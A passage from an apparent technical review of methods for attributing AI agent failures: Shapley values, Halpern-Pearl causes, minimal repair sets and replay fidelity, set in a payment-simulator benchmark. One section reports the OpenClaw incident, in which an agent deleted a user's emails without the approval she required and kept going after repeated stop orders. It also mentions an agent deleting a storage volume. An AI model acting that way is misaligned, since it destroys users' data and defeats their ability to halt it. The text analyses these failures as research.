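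*FinalityBench* (Sharma, 2026) describes the simulated shop in which the agents work. Four systems record each payment from the messages they receive: the payment processor, the shop's ledger, its order system and its bank feed. The simulator delays, duplicates, reorders or drops some of these messages, so the four systems' records of the same order can differ. The agent reads the records through tools, then ships the goods, refunds the customer, retries the payment or passes the case to a human analyst. It can't take back a shipment, and it has eight minutes to ship before the customer cancels.

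### A $28.00 loss on a $24.99 order

In Sharma's main example, a customer's payment of $24.99 went through, but the simulator dropped the message that would have reported it to the processor. It also delivered a message to the bank feed out of order. The program kept checking the processor, found no completed payment and passed the case to an analyst. The shop ended up $28.00 behind a reference program that is given each payment's outcome in advance, a loss larger than the order itself. In the simulator, goods cost the shop 60% of the selling price, so it missed a profit of $10.00, and the analyst cost another $18.

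Seven messages were faulty. Repairing either the dropped message or the reordered one and rerunning the program recovers the full $28, presumably because the program would have shipped the goods if it had seen the payment in either system. The other five faults made no difference.

For the Shapley values, the players are the faulty messages, and v(S) is the extra loss when only the faults in S are present. Neither of the two important faults adds any loss alone, but together they add $28, so each has a Shapley value of ½ (0 + 28) = $14.

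Another method in the test could change only the program's actions. Shipping immediately would have avoided the loss, so this method attributed the full $28 to the decision not to ship. But when the program made that decision, it had no evidence that the money had arrived.

### A cause missing from the model

In a structural causal model, only a listed variable can be a cause. If the model lists only the program's actions and the outcome, the dropped message is part of the fixed background, and every replay drops it again. The method can then return one of the program's actions or nothing. It returns an action whenever some alternative would have avoided the loss, and in hindsight we can usually find one. Once we know that the payment went through, shipping at the first opportunity is obviously right. Sharma acknowledges that no experiment is needed to show that such a method never finds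 an infrastructure fault, because its list of variables doesn't include any.

Sharma argues that published replay methods, including those of Shah and of Lin and colleagues, have the same gap. That is a bit harsh on Shah, whose five operations include replacing a tool's result. An investigator could use that operation to change the processor's answer to "payment complete", and would probably find that the program then shipped the goods. This would point to the processor's data instead of the program, but it would not reveal that a message to the bank feed mattered just as much. Sharma also says that the method in the test is a simplified stand-in and that its scores don't apply to any published tool.

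Adding infrastructure to the model means deciding what counts as one fault. Sharma first grouped faults by type, such as delays or duplicates. Combining these groups failed to reproduce the actual deliveries in 199 of 240 episodes, because the faults affect one another. For example, two messages may be close enough to swap places only because a delay has bunched them together. Sharma then compared each run's deliveries with the fault-free deliveries for the same order and made every difference a variable. This gave an average of 7.6 faults per episode and a maximum of 12.

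In the $24.99 order, undoing a single message reordering recovers the whole loss. This is hard to reconcile with Sharma's finding in *FinalityBench* that reordering messages changed none of the programs' decisions.

### Splitting the loss three ways

Sharma divides each loss between the infrastructure and the program before looking at individual messages. Let L(p, w) be the loss when program p runs with the faults w that actually occurred. Let w₀ be the same order with every message repaired, and p* the best available program that has no inside information. Then

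L(p, w) = [L(p, w) − L(p, w₀)] + [L(p, w₀) − L(p*, w₀)] + L(p*, w₀)

The first bracket is the infrastructure effect, or how much the faults cost this program. The second is the policy differential, or how much worse the program does than p* when the messages have no faults. The last term is the residual, or how much even p* would lose. The intermediate terms cancel, so the three parts always add up to the loss. For the $24.99 order, the parts are $28, $0 and $0, because the program handles that order perfectly when all the messages arrive.

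Sharma applied the split to four programs across the whole benchmark. The amounts below are calculated from the percentages in *CausalLoss-Fin* and rounded to the nearest dollar.

| Program | Mean loss | Infrastructure effect | Policy differential | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ships at the first sign of payment | $167 | −$11 | $147 | $31 |
| Follows a fixed procedure | $214 | $160 | $22 | $31 |
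| Alternates between checking and deciding (used in the main example) | $134 | $80 | $23 | $31 |
| Waits for confirmation (p*) | $31 | $0 | $0 | $31 |

The residual is the same in every row because it doesn't depend on which program is being judged. It comes mainly from payments whose outcome is still unknown when the shipping deadline passes.

The first program has a negative infrastructure effect, so the faults saved it money on average. It ships as soon as the ledger shows any activity, and the faults sometimes remove a message that would have triggered a bad shipment. The policy differential can also be negative, because p* is the best program overall but not on every order. In 6.9% of episodes the program under study did better than p*, in one case by $1,442.60. Because some of the three terms can be negative, Sharma doesn't call them shares.

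The split also depends on which change is made first, and this matters more for assigning blame. Sharma's formula repairs the messages first and then replaces the program. The simulator also lets the agent query a payment's true state directly, and message faults can't affect this query. The program p* waits for the query to confirm the outcome before doing anything irreversible, and in *FinalityBench* it correctly handled every order with a lost message of this kind. Replacing the program first therefore removes the $28 loss while the messages are still faulty, so the infrastructure effect is zero. Averaging over the two sequences, as a Shapley calculation would, assigns $14 to the program and $14 to the infrastructure.

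It is fair to criticize the program for not querying the payment's true state, rather than for failing to ship without evidence, as the action-only method did.

### 545 failures with known causes

To check the methods, Sharma needed failures whose causes were known in advance. For the infrastructure failures, Sharma took orders that a program handled without loss, added chosen faults and confirmed that the program then lost money. Another 180 episodes contained only harmless faults, and the program lost money anyway. Every episode included harmless faults as distractors. In an earlier version without them, a rule that always named the earliest faulty message scored 100%.

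The middle four columns give the percentage of episodes in which each method's top answer was correct, with the number of episodes in brackets. The last column gives the average number of replays per episode.

| Method | One fault (169) | Two faults, both needed (126) | Two faults, either enough (70) | Program at fault (180) | Replays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the last irreversible action | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 1.0 |
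| Name the earliest faulty message | 7 | 13 | 53 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Change only the program's actions | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 70.5 |
| Repair one message at a time | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 8.4 |
| Rank actions and single repairs together | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 78.0 |
| Find a minimal repair set | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 2.3 |
| Calculate Shapley values | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 280.1 |

The two methods that can identify only actions as causes attributed $114,383.40 of losses caused by the infrastructure to the programs. The earliest-message rule attributed all 180 failures that the programs caused to the infrastructure. It chose correctly between program and infrastructure in 67% of episodes, but only because the infrastructure was at fault in that share.

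Sharma also measured how much of the $82,488.60 in losses caused by infrastructure the repairs would recover. The action-only method led to no recovery because it named past decisions, which an operator can't repair. The earliest-message rule recovered 12.5% and single repairs 82.4%. Minimal repair sets and Shapley values both led to full recovery.

These perfect scores are less impressive than they look, because Sharma used replays in the same simulator both to define the correct answers and to find them. Where both faults were needed, naming either one presumably counted as correct. The failures in the table are more informative. Like ablation, single repairs miss redundant causes, so they find nothing when either fault alone is enough to cause the failure.

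Faults also interacted when Sharma had not planted any causes. In 27.8% of 320 episodes with infrastructure losses (95% interval 23.3% to 32.3%), the effects of single repairs did not add up to the total infrastructure effect. This can happen as it does in the $24.99 order, where each of the two successful repairs recovers the full $28 loss, so their effects add up to $56. In 5.6% of the episodes, no single repair recovered anything, although the faults together had caused a loss.

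The replay counts differ so much because the methods produce different things. An exact Shapley calculation tries every subset of the faults, which takes 128 runs for seven faults and 4,096 for twelve. A search for a minimal repair set can stop at the first repair that works. It averaged only 2.3 replays, which suggests that it usually tried the right message early, so a search in random order would probably take longer.

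Both replay counts would be higher for a language-model agent. If each change were run 20 times, 2.3 replays would become 46 and 280.1 would become about 5,600. The investigator would also have to decide how far the average loss must fall for a change to count as a repair.

Language models might not make these particular mistakes either. In *FinalityBench*, Sharma separately tested three of them on 86 episodes each. They queried the payment's true state in 99.6% of episodes, without being told to prefer that option. One of them, gemini-3.6-flash, lost nothing on the orders with a lost message. The $114,383.40 therefore can't be used to estimate how much infrastructure faults would cost a business whose agents use language models.

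### Three patterns and four verdicts

Sharma's episodes contain two of the three patterns that best distinguish the methods. These are joint necessity, where a loss requires both faults, and overdetermination, where either fault alone is enough. The third is preemption, where one fault causes the loss before the other can act, as when the PocketOS agent deleted the volume before a scheduled clean-up job ran.

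Let A and B be two faults that are both present, and L the loss:

- Joint necessity: L = A ∧ B
- Overdetermination: L = A ∨ B
- Preemption: Hₐ = A, Hᵦ = B ∧ ¬Hₐ, L = Hₐ ∨ Hᵦ

In the last line, Hₐ = 1 means that fault A produced the loss and Hᵦ = 1 means that fault B did. In the actual run, Hₐ = 1 and Hᵦ = 0. Solving the equations for each combination of faults gives these outcomes:

| Faults present | Joint necessity | Overdetermination | Preemption |
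|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | no loss | no loss | no loss |
| A only | no loss | loss | loss |
| B only | no loss | loss | loss |
| Both (the actual run) | loss | loss | loss |

Single-change replay compares the last row with the two rows above it. When the faults are jointly necessary, repairing either one prevents the loss, so replay finds both. In the other two patterns, the loss still occurs whichever fault we repair, so replay finds neither.

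A fault's Shapley value here is the average of what it adds to the loss when it joins first and when it joins second. In joint necessity, A adds nothing if it joins first and the whole loss if second, which gives ½ (0 + 1) = ½. In overdetermination and preemption, A adds the whole loss if it joins first and nothing if second, which gives ½ (1 + 0) = ½. The same is true of B, so every Shapley value is ½.

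Under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, when the faults are jointly necessary, each is a cause because it passes the but-for test. The verdicts for the other two patterns are the same as for the PocketOS variants. In overdetermination, preventing the loss requires changing both faults, so A and B are two parts of one cause.

In the preemption case, the loss depends on A if we hold Hᵦ at its actual value of 0. The loss does not depend on B, whichever variables we hold at their actual values. A is therefore a cause, and B is neither a cause nor part of one.

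*Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans* (Alechina, Halpern and Logan, 2017) defines the degree of responsibility as one divided by the number of variables changed or held fixed. For each fault, that number is one in joint necessity, which gives a degree of 1, and two in overdetermination, which gives ½. In preemption, A gets ½ because Hᵦ has to be held fixed, and B gets 0.

| Pattern | Modified Halpern-Pearl definition | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value | Single-change replay |
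|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint necessity | A is a cause, B is a cause | A 1, B 1 | A ½, B ½ | finds A and B |
| Overdetermination | A and B are parts of one cause | A ½, B ½ | A ½, B ½ | finds no cause |
| Preemption | A is a cause, B is not | A ½, B 0 | A ½, B ½ | finds no cause |

Under the older rule of Chockler and Halpern, which ignores held variables, A would normally get 1 in the preemption row.

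From the Shapley values alone, an engineer couldn't tell whether to repair one fault or both, and an auditor couldn't tell whether B did anything. Overdetermination and preemption have identical columns in the table of outcomes, so no method that uses only the presence of faults and the final loss can distinguish them. Only the Halpern-Pearl definition and the grade based on it identify A as a cause and rule out B, and this requires the extra variables Hₐ and Hᵦ.

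*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) gives another example of the same contrast. A bank rejects all women and checks only men's credit. Alice has bad credit, but the bank rejects her without checking it. SHAP, a widely used tool that applies Shapley values to a model's inputs, tends to divide responsibility about equally between her gender and her credit. Changing either one alone would not get her the loan. Under the Halpern-Pearl definition, which holds fixed the fact that Alice did not fail a credit check, her gender caused the rejection and her credit did not.

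Lee and Bareinboim's remedy, choosing a more specific outcome, also helps the other two methods. If the outcome is "fault A produced the loss", then v is 1 whenever A is present and 0 otherwise. A's Shapley value becomes ½ (1 + 1) = 1 and B's becomes 0, and single-change replay also identifies A. This works well when a log records which fault produced the loss, but without such a record the investigator would have to know the answer before choosing the outcome.

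An investigator can also run the Halpern-Pearl test by replay. In the PocketOS variant, the investigator would rerun the events without the agent's request while preventing the clean-up job from deleting anything. That takes two changes at once, so a tool that makes only one at a time will miss the cause.

The verdict on overdetermination also depends on the choice of variables. Halpern shows that if the model records whether A alone, B alone or both together produced the loss, each fault becomes a full cause. Each fault's degree of responsibility stays at ½, because the investigator now has to hold one of the new variables fixed. Dyrkolbotn (2017) argues in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* that the two main theories in the Halpern-Pearl tradition violate a constraint derived from the ordinary meanings of preemption and overdetermination.

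The time needed to compute a Halpern-Pearl verdict depends on the equations. Alechina and colleagues prove that checking a cause takes polynomial time if no equation contains "not". The equations for joint necessity and overdetermination meet this condition, but the one for Hᵦ does not. In tests by Urbaniak and colleagues, an exact search for causes timed out at 17 variables. They propose a score that averages over sampled witnesses instead of searching for one, and it picked the right cause 85% of the time with 89 variables. Sampling can miss a cause that only a rare witness reveals, and it requires a causal model that can simulate the alternatives.

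### What a minimal repair set leaves out

A minimal repair set is a group of faults whose joint repair prevents the loss, with no unnecessary members. Sharma looks for the smallest such group and compares it to a but-for cause made up of several events. Minimal repair sets also closely resemble Halpern-Pearl causes. The two are identical if the model contains only the faults and the outcome, because holding a fault at its actual value then changes nothing and the choice of witness makes no difference.

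A failure can have more than one minimal repair set. In joint necessity, {A} and {B} are both minimal repair sets, and a search that stops at the first success returns whichever it tried first. For the $24.99 order, it would name either the dropped message or the reordered one. An operator who wants to prevent the loss needs only one of them. But an auditor who took the answer as a complete list of causes would leave out the supplier of the other system because of the order of the search.

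*Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (Bertossi, 2026) proves a similar result for the diagnosis of faulty systems. Here, a diagnosis is a set of components that, if assumed faulty, make the observed behaviour possible. In one example, an And-gate feeds an Or-gate whose other input is 1. The Or-gate should therefore output 1, but it outputs 0. A faulty Or-gate is enough to explain this, but a faulty And-gate alone is not, because a working Or-gate would still output 1 from its other input.

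Bertossi uses a definition in which each member of a joint cause counts as a cause. Under this definition, he shows that a component is a but-for cause exactly when it is a diagnosis by itself, and an actual cause exactly when it belongs to some minimal diagnosis. Finding every cause therefore requires finding every minimal diagnosis. A cause's degree of responsibility is 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal diagnosis that contains it.

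That can be a lot of work. *From Causes for Database Queries to Repairs and Model-Based Diagnosis and Back* (2015) shows that the number of minimal repairs can grow exponentially with the size of a database. For example, suppose a system has ten pairs of faults and fails whenever both faults in any pair are present. The engineer has to repair one fault from each pair, and there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to do it.

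Searching for the smallest set can also miss causes. In the refund example with two outdated sources, the search would stop at the model's draft or the missing check, since repairing either would prevent the failure. It would never report the page and the note, which together form a larger minimal set.

Under preemption, the minimal repair set differs from the Halpern-Pearl cause. The minimal repair set is {A, B}, because the loss would still have occurred if either fault had remained. This is the right answer for an engineer who wants to prevent the loss from happening again, but it includes B, which did not produce the loss. The set {A, B} is not a Halpern-Pearl cause, because A passes the test alone.

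For an incident as small as the $24.99 order, an auditor can avoid the first of these problems with only seven replays, one for each faulty message. Those replays are enough to show that either of two repairs would have worked.

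## The OpenClaw inbox deletion and failures blamed on memory

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, told an AI agent to suggest emails to delete and to wait for her approval. The agent deleted more than 200 without asking. Yue said it had lost her instruction while summarising a long history, but nobody has published a test of that causal explanation. Sharma could rerun a failed payment because the simulator controlled everything the program saw. Testing Yue's explanation would require an equally faithful copy of her mailbox, the agent's history and the software that connected them.

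### Yue's account

The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that ran on Yue's Mac mini and received instructions from her phone. Willison (2026) quotes her instruction, which ended "don't action until I tell you to". The instruction had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which replaces a long history with a summary, and she wrote that the instruction disappeared during that step.

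In her screenshots, she asks the agent at 6:00 p.m. what it is doing, then writes "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent keeps issuing commands, one with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), Yue said that she couldn't stop it from her phone and ran to the computer.

The figure of more than 200 emails comes from TechBriefly (2026). AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that the agent reportedly tried to delete Yue's emails. CoClaw's *Summer Yue and the Inbox Deletion That Made Approval Feel Fragile* points out that the public has neither the session logs nor a post-mortem from the developers. The explanation therefore rests on Yue's own posts.

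### Two failures with different candidate causes

The agent began deleting without approval and continued after Yue told it to stop. A lost instruction could explain why it began, but not why it continued, because Yue sent the stop messages after the deletions had begun.

The first failure could also have happened because the summary kept the instruction and the model disregarded it. When Yue later asked about the instruction, the agent answered that it remembered it and had violated it, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. Like the PocketOS agent's confession, this is weak evidence, because a model can learn what an instruction was from a question about it. Or a second instruction may have led the agent to act. Yue had deleted every "be proactive" line she could find in its settings, but she says in Windows Central's *Meta's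 safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* that she may have missed one.

The second failure may have happened because the scaffold didn't treat her messages as orders to stop. The notes for *openclaw 2026.2.24*, a version that Openclaw Newsletter listed alongside news of the deletion, add "stop openclaw" and the exact phrase "do not do that" to the phrases that abort a run. Before that update, the scaffold presumably passed both to the model as ordinary messages, if it passed them on at all. By default, OpenClaw now delivers such messages at the next model call, while two other settings hold them until the run ends. According to OpenClaw's *Steering queue*, even the default does not interrupt a tool that is already running. These documents describe later versions, so they don't show which rule applied to Yue. If the default was the same in February, the model probably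 saw at least one of her messages, because it issued several commands during those minutes.

Even if Yue is right about the summary, the failure involved components other than memory. The scaffold triggered the compaction, and Tom's Hardware reports that OpenClaw has a file, MEMORY.md, whose contents survive compaction. The agent wrote a rule against unapproved bulk deletions into its memory only after the incident. If the rule had been in that file earlier, it might have prevented the deletions, so its absence may also be a but-for cause.

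### A replay that could decide

To test the first failure, an investigator would restore the agent and the mailbox to their state after the compaction and before the first deletion. The investigator would then edit only the history that the model reads, as Causal Agent Replay's context operation allows, and let the agent continue many times from each of three versions. The first version lacks Yue's instruction, the second includes it, and the third has neutral text of the same length in its place, such as a description of the mail folders. The third version is a control, because any added text lengthens the history and moves the text after it, and the model may react to that alone.

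| Explanation | Instruction removed | Instruction restored | Neutral text instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes because the instruction is missing | deletes | waits | deletes |
| The model disregards the instruction | deletes | deletes | deletes |
| Any extra text changes what the agent does | deletes | waits | waits |

Two different sequences of events could produce the second row. The summary may have kept an instruction that the model disregarded, or it may have dropped one that the model would have disregarded anyway. Replay can't distinguish between these cases, but reading the summary, if it was recorded, would show which one occurred.

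Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent deletes emails in 45 of 50 continuations without the instruction, 15 of 50 with it and 44 of 50 with neutral text. The drop from 45 to 15 is then due to the instruction itself rather than the extra length. Ignoring sampling error, the bound used for the refund agent gives a probability of at least (0.9 − 0.3)/0.9, or 67%, that the loss of the instruction was a but-for cause. Restoring the instruction still leaves a 30% failure rate.

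The second failure requires a separate replay from 6:01 p.m., with "Do not do that" placed directly in the model's context. If the agent nearly always stops, the scaffold probably failed to deliver the message. Checking a log of everything that entered the context would take less work than a replay and would settle whether the message arrived.

Because the mailbox is the same in every set, the comparison measures only the effect of what the agent is shown. By Yue's account, a smaller inbox would not have triggered compaction. That makes the inbox's size a but-for cause too, but this replay can't detect it. The restriction matters more if the investigator starts the replay late. By 6:02 p.m. many emails were already gone, so an edited history would no longer match the mailbox. The same problem arises when a refund has already gone out.

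Pakhomov and Nijkamp use the term "controlled direct effect" for what is measured with the world held fixed. The total effect of the lost instruction includes the deletions that followed from it. To measure the total effect, the investigator has to start the replay before the first deletion or change the history and the mailbox together.

### Four ways to alter a history

Pakhomov and Nijkamp sort history edits into four classes, and each has a version for the inbox:

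- Healed history repairs an error in place. The investigator puts Yue's instruction back into the summary.
- A placebo history has the same length and number of turns, with inert or idealised content. The neutral text belongs here.
- Counterfactual injection inserts an error where none occurred. The investigator gives the agent on the test inbox, which had behaved well, a summary without the instruction.
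- A provenance swap keeps the words identical and changes their apparent source. The investigator moves the instruction from a message by Yue into a note by the agent.

The last class suggests that compaction may matter even when it preserves every word, because it can turn a user's order into a line of a summary. Yue's account doesn't mention this possibility. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, cited by Pakhomov and Nijkamp, models were shown wrong claims in short maths and logic problems. They explicitly corrected 23 to 93 percentage points more of the claims when the same words came from a user, a tool or memory than when they appeared as the model's own reasoning. Nobody has shown that a similar change makes models less likely to follow an approval rule, but an investigator who finds the instruction in the summary should still test the effect of putting it back in the user's message.

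### Copies that agree with one another and not with the original

All these comparisons depend on the restored state matching the agent's original state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested whether it does on AgentCE-Bench, a benchmark of simulated tasks with tools that can fail at random. They replaced the language model with a fixed program, so any difference between runs had to come from the environment.

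They saved 24 states partway through tasks and computed a hash of each, a short fingerprint that changes if any saved detail changes. To check the hashes, they made 45 small edits, and the hash changed every time. They then restored each state five times, gave every copy the same random seed, and let the copies continue.

The five restored copies agreed with one another in all 24 states. But they differed from the live run, which had never stopped, in 9 of 24 states (38%) when 5% of tool calls failed and in 20 of 24 (83%) when 20% failed. Runs with unrelated random numbers would differ in about 45% and 84% of states, so the restored copies matched the live run only slightly more often than unrelated runs would.

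The cause was that the snapshot omitted one number, the simulator's position in its random sequence. The simulator decides whether a tool call fails by drawing the next value from this sequence. If the live run had already drawn 30 values, for example, its next call would use the 31st. Every copy started from the same wrong position, and the hashes matched because a hash covers only what the snapshot contains.

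Pakhomov and Nijkamp fixed this by saving the position with the snapshot and restoring it before each continuation. All 24 states then matched the live run at both failure rates. Rebuilding a state by replaying all the recorded actions with the same seed worked equally well. Without a common seed, the unrepaired copies disagreed with each other in 17 and 22 states at the two rates, so comparing copies can reveal the fault only when they draw different random numbers.

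A second environment, AppWorld, simulates applications that agents operate through program calls. Pakhomov and Nijkamp copied saved database files back into place and found that the software silently kept using a version in its working memory. After they reset it, all 25 restored copies matched. An investigator who returned 200 emails to Yue's inbox could make a similar mistake if the mail program kept using its old list of messages.

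### Replay certificates

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that anyone who attributes a failure to an agent's history should publish a replay certificate, which is the measured rate at which restored runs agree with the original when the investigator changes nothing. The investigator has to compare the restored runs with the live run or one rebuilt from the recorded actions, because agreement among copies is not enough. The investigator also has to choose the acceptable rate or margin beforehand.

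To say what would have happened in this particular run, an investigator needs restored runs that repeat it exactly under the same randomness. A claim about failure rates requires only that unedited restored runs fail about as often as live runs. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no certificate of either kind of agreement in the published methods they examined, including those of Shah, Ma and colleagues, and Lin and colleagues.

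Pakhomov and Nijkamp also admit that the final grade was the same in all 24 states under every condition. The fixed program retried each failed call until it succeeded, so the failures changed the steps it took but not the result. Someone who compared only grades would have judged the faulty snapshots perfect. The experiment therefore does not show a bad snapshot producing a wrong attribution, and they say that the effect on agents run by language models is unmeasured. It could well be larger, since every failed call adds an error message to the model's context, and enough of them could trigger another compaction.

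The agent ran only once on Yue's live inbox, so nobody can measure how often it would have failed. The nearest substitute is to repeat the recorded actions on a copy of the original mailbox and check that each tool returns the recorded result. The investigator can then repeatedly let the agent continue from that point without edits and count how often it starts deleting. If it almost never does, either the original deletion was rare or the restored agent differs from the original in some way.

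### What hosted models allow

The model is also part of the restored system, and many agents reach it through a provider's servers. Pakhomov and Nijkamp resent three byte-identical requests to a hosted model with the same seed, and none of the four pairs of replies they could compare matched. All 34 calls matched on a server they controlled. The hosted sample is tiny, and the provider may have ignored the seed without saying so.

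Setting the temperature to zero doesn't guarantee a repeat either, as Shah noted, and differences accumulate quickly. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp regenerated whole episodes, 52 of 56 calls had diverged from the original run, leaving about one comparable call per episode.

With a hosted model, an investigator can therefore usually compare failure rates but can't say what this run would have done with the same random numbers. The three-way test of Yue's instruction is still possible, and is safest if the investigator alternates between the three versions over the same period, so that any change on the provider's side affects them equally. An investigator can also replay the model's recorded replies, but only up to the first edit, because after that the model is responding to a different history.

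### What 590 compactions did to an agent

Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, ran this kind of comparison on software close to Yue's. They adapted OpenClaw's compaction program for an agent working in AppWorld, with MiniMax-M3 as both agent and summariser. At each of 590 compactions, they continued the run both with the model reading the history from just before the compaction and with it reading the new summary. They made three to five continuations of each kind, 4,640 in all, and stopped each after at most five actions.

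The new summary caused AppWorld to reject 0.108 more actions per continuation at the first step. It also made the agent repeat earlier calls. Over five actions, rejected and repeated actions together rose by 0.509 per continuation (95% interval 0.432 to 0.588). Pakhomov and Nijkamp reproduced this figure from the released data.

Min and colleagues also measured how much recent events still influenced the agent's next action. They compared its choices with those it made when it could read the full history, on a scale from 0 (identical choices) to 1 (no overlap). The distance was 0.149 when the agent could read the recent events word for word, 0.233 when they had been summarized and 0.289 when they were missing. By this measure, summarizing recent events was closer to omitting them than to keeping the original text.

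With the smallest context, about 2,000 tokens (word fragments), the agent ended a finished task in 45% of samples after a summary, compared with 67% with the full history. After a summary, it more often kept acting or added unnecessary text. This may help explain why an agent wouldn't stop clearing an inbox, although recognising that a task is finished is different from obeying an order to stop.

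These results may understate the harm from a lost instruction, because an AppWorld agent can look up a forgotten fact by querying the application again, while Yue's agent could not have found the instruction to wait for approval in the mailbox. Min and colleagues also restored states by repeating the recorded actions, but checked only a hash of the action list, not the resulting states. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found AppWorld deterministic in their own small tests, which makes a serious mismatch between the original and restored states unlikely.

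### Summaries before failures and successes

Five actions are too few to show whether a summary made a task fail. In a follow-up, *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026), Min, Wu and colleagues let the agent continue to the end of the task nine times with each summary and nine times without it. They switched off further compaction so that each comparison tested a single summary.

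| | Failed runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 15 | 67 |
| Summaries tested | 67 | 130 |
| Summaries that lowered the success rate | 20 (30%) | 27 (21%) |
| Runs with at least one such summary | 12 (80%) | 22 (33%) |

Most summaries that preceded a failure were harmless, and a fair number of harmful ones preceded a success. Some of the 20 and 27 are probably due to chance, because each estimate rests on nine continuations, and because four summaries in the failed runs appeared to raise the success rate. Only 11 of the 197 summaries lowered the success rate by more than 50 percentage points.

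The last row looks worse for compaction, but the failed runs also had more than twice as many summaries each (4.5 against 1.9), so they had more chances to contain a harmful one. An auditor who knows only that Yue's agent compacted its history before it failed has reason to test that summary, but not yet enough evidence to blame it.

Min and colleagues prove that, on average over runs, the harms of the individual summaries add up exactly to the total drop in success rate caused by compaction. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time with no compaction, 80% with only the first summary in place and 50% when a second follows. The first summary's harm is 10 points and the second's is 30, which add up to the full 40-point drop.

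Unlike Shapley values, these amounts depend on the order of events. If the second summary does damage only because the first had already dropped a detail, all of that joint damage is attributed to the second. The Claude Code bug that repeatedly cleared the model's earlier reasoning would pose the same difficulty, because each clearing removed more from a history that earlier clearings had already reduced.

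### Errors that stay in memory

Memory can also fail by storing false information. In *When Errors Become Memories*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave chatbots either a correct or a wrong answer at the third turn of 15-turn conversations and tracked the effects. A wrong answer can influence later turns through the chatbot's stored notes and through the user's next question. The researchers tested all four combinations, with the error in neither, only the notes, only the question, or both. A language model played the user.

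With the small model Qwen2.5-7B, the share of ordinary replies containing the error was 58 percentage points higher after one turn than in the error-free conversations. After twelve turns, the difference was only 4 points. The error lasted longer in the notes, and a direct question could still bring it out after it had disappeared from ordinary replies. An investigator who reads only the latest replies could therefore wrongly conclude that the agent has forgotten an error.

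Xiao and colleagues then repaired the notes, the conversation or both before the third turn after the error. Repairing the conversation meant restoring the dialogue history and the previous reply.

| Repair | Remaining effect of the error | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.178 | |
| Conversation | 0.129 | 27.5% |
| Stored notes | 0.053 | 70.2% |
| Both | 0.003 | 98.3% |

The two single repairs add up to 97.7%, close to the joint repair's 98.3%, so their order hardly matters. A Shapley calculation gives the notes ½ [70.2 + (98.3 − 27.5)] = 70.5 points and the conversation 27.8. Single-change replay and Shapley values agree here because the two routes barely interact. Both routes run through what the agent carries forward, so an analysis of whole components would identify the cause only as "memory", which is less helpful to whoever has to make the repair.

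These results come from chatbots without tools. Xiao and colleagues also kept only the conversations in which the error had entered the notes, 125 of 144 for this model, so the percentages measure the effect of a stored error rather than how often agents store one.

### When the replacement is not neutral

In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents play repeated games in which both players do well by cooperating but each is tempted to exploit the other. In one game, the Trust Game, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in only 6.9% of decisions when it could see the last 80 rounds. When Liu and colleagues replaced all but the latest two of those rounds with invented records of mutual cooperation, cooperation rose to 97.4%.

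The history still covered 80 rounds, so its length alone can't explain the collapse. However, the invented rounds were favourable rather than neutral. When the same model was given only the last two rounds, it cooperated 50.8% of the time. Part of the recovery therefore seems to come from removing the bad record, and the rest from the invented good record.

The inbox replay would have the same problem if the investigator replaced Yue's instruction with a statement that she had approved the deletions. The agent's response would show how it treats approval, but little about the effect of a missing instruction.

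### Why a retrieval log can't identify the bad memory

An auditor looking for a harmful note can check which notes the agent retrieved in successful and failed runs, which takes less compute than replaying them. But *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (Behnam, 2026) proves that this check can't determine any note's Shapley value if the agent retrieves the same number of notes every time, however long the log.

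Suppose an agent always retrieves two notes and succeeds 70% of the time. Its success rate without notes might be 50%, with each note adding 10 points, or 30%, with each note adding 20. More runs with two notes would not distinguish these cases, because both give 70% for every pair. Runs with one note would, because the success rate would be 60% in the first case and 50% in the second. When the notes differ in value, a log of two-note runs can still show which of two notes is better, but not whether either one helps or harms.

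Behnam checked 55 configurations of fourteen standard memory benchmarks and found no note whose value could be determined from the log. The remedy is to vary how many notes the agent retrieves and to include relevant notes it has seldom used. On HotpotQA questions with a shared store of notes, this raised the share of notes whose value could be determined from 0.1% to 79.7% and lowered accuracy by 2.6 points. The operator has to accept the lower accuracy before anything goes wrong, because after a failure the only way to vary what the agent retrieved is to replay the run.

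## The card game Goofspiel and agents that react to one another

An agent's memory affects its own later actions, and when several agents work together, each one's actions also affect the others'. This is a problem for the Halpern-Pearl definition, which lets an investigator change one agent's action while holding another's at its actual value, even if the second agent would never have acted that way after the change. Most research on the problem is about assassins, card players, doctors or cars, and uses "agent" for any decision maker, human or software.

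### An antidote in the wrong glass

*Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) gives an example with a bodyguard and an assassin. The bodyguard can put an antidote into the victim's water or wine. The assassin watches and then poisons whichever drink has no antidote. The bodyguard chooses the water, the assassin poisons the wine, and the victim dies.

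The bodyguard couldn't have saved the victim, because the assassin would have poisoned the water if the antidote had gone into the wine. But the modified Halpern-Pearl definition counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause, because the victim lives if we hold fixed that the poison went into the wine and move the antidote there too.

The same thing can happen without malice. Suppose a checker copies one of two databases as a precaution, and a planner then runs a faulty update on whichever database isn't busy. Let C be the database that the checker copies, P the one that the planner updates, and L the loss of data:

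- C = 1
- P = 3 − C (the planner avoids the busy database)
- L = 1 if P ≠ C, and 0 otherwise

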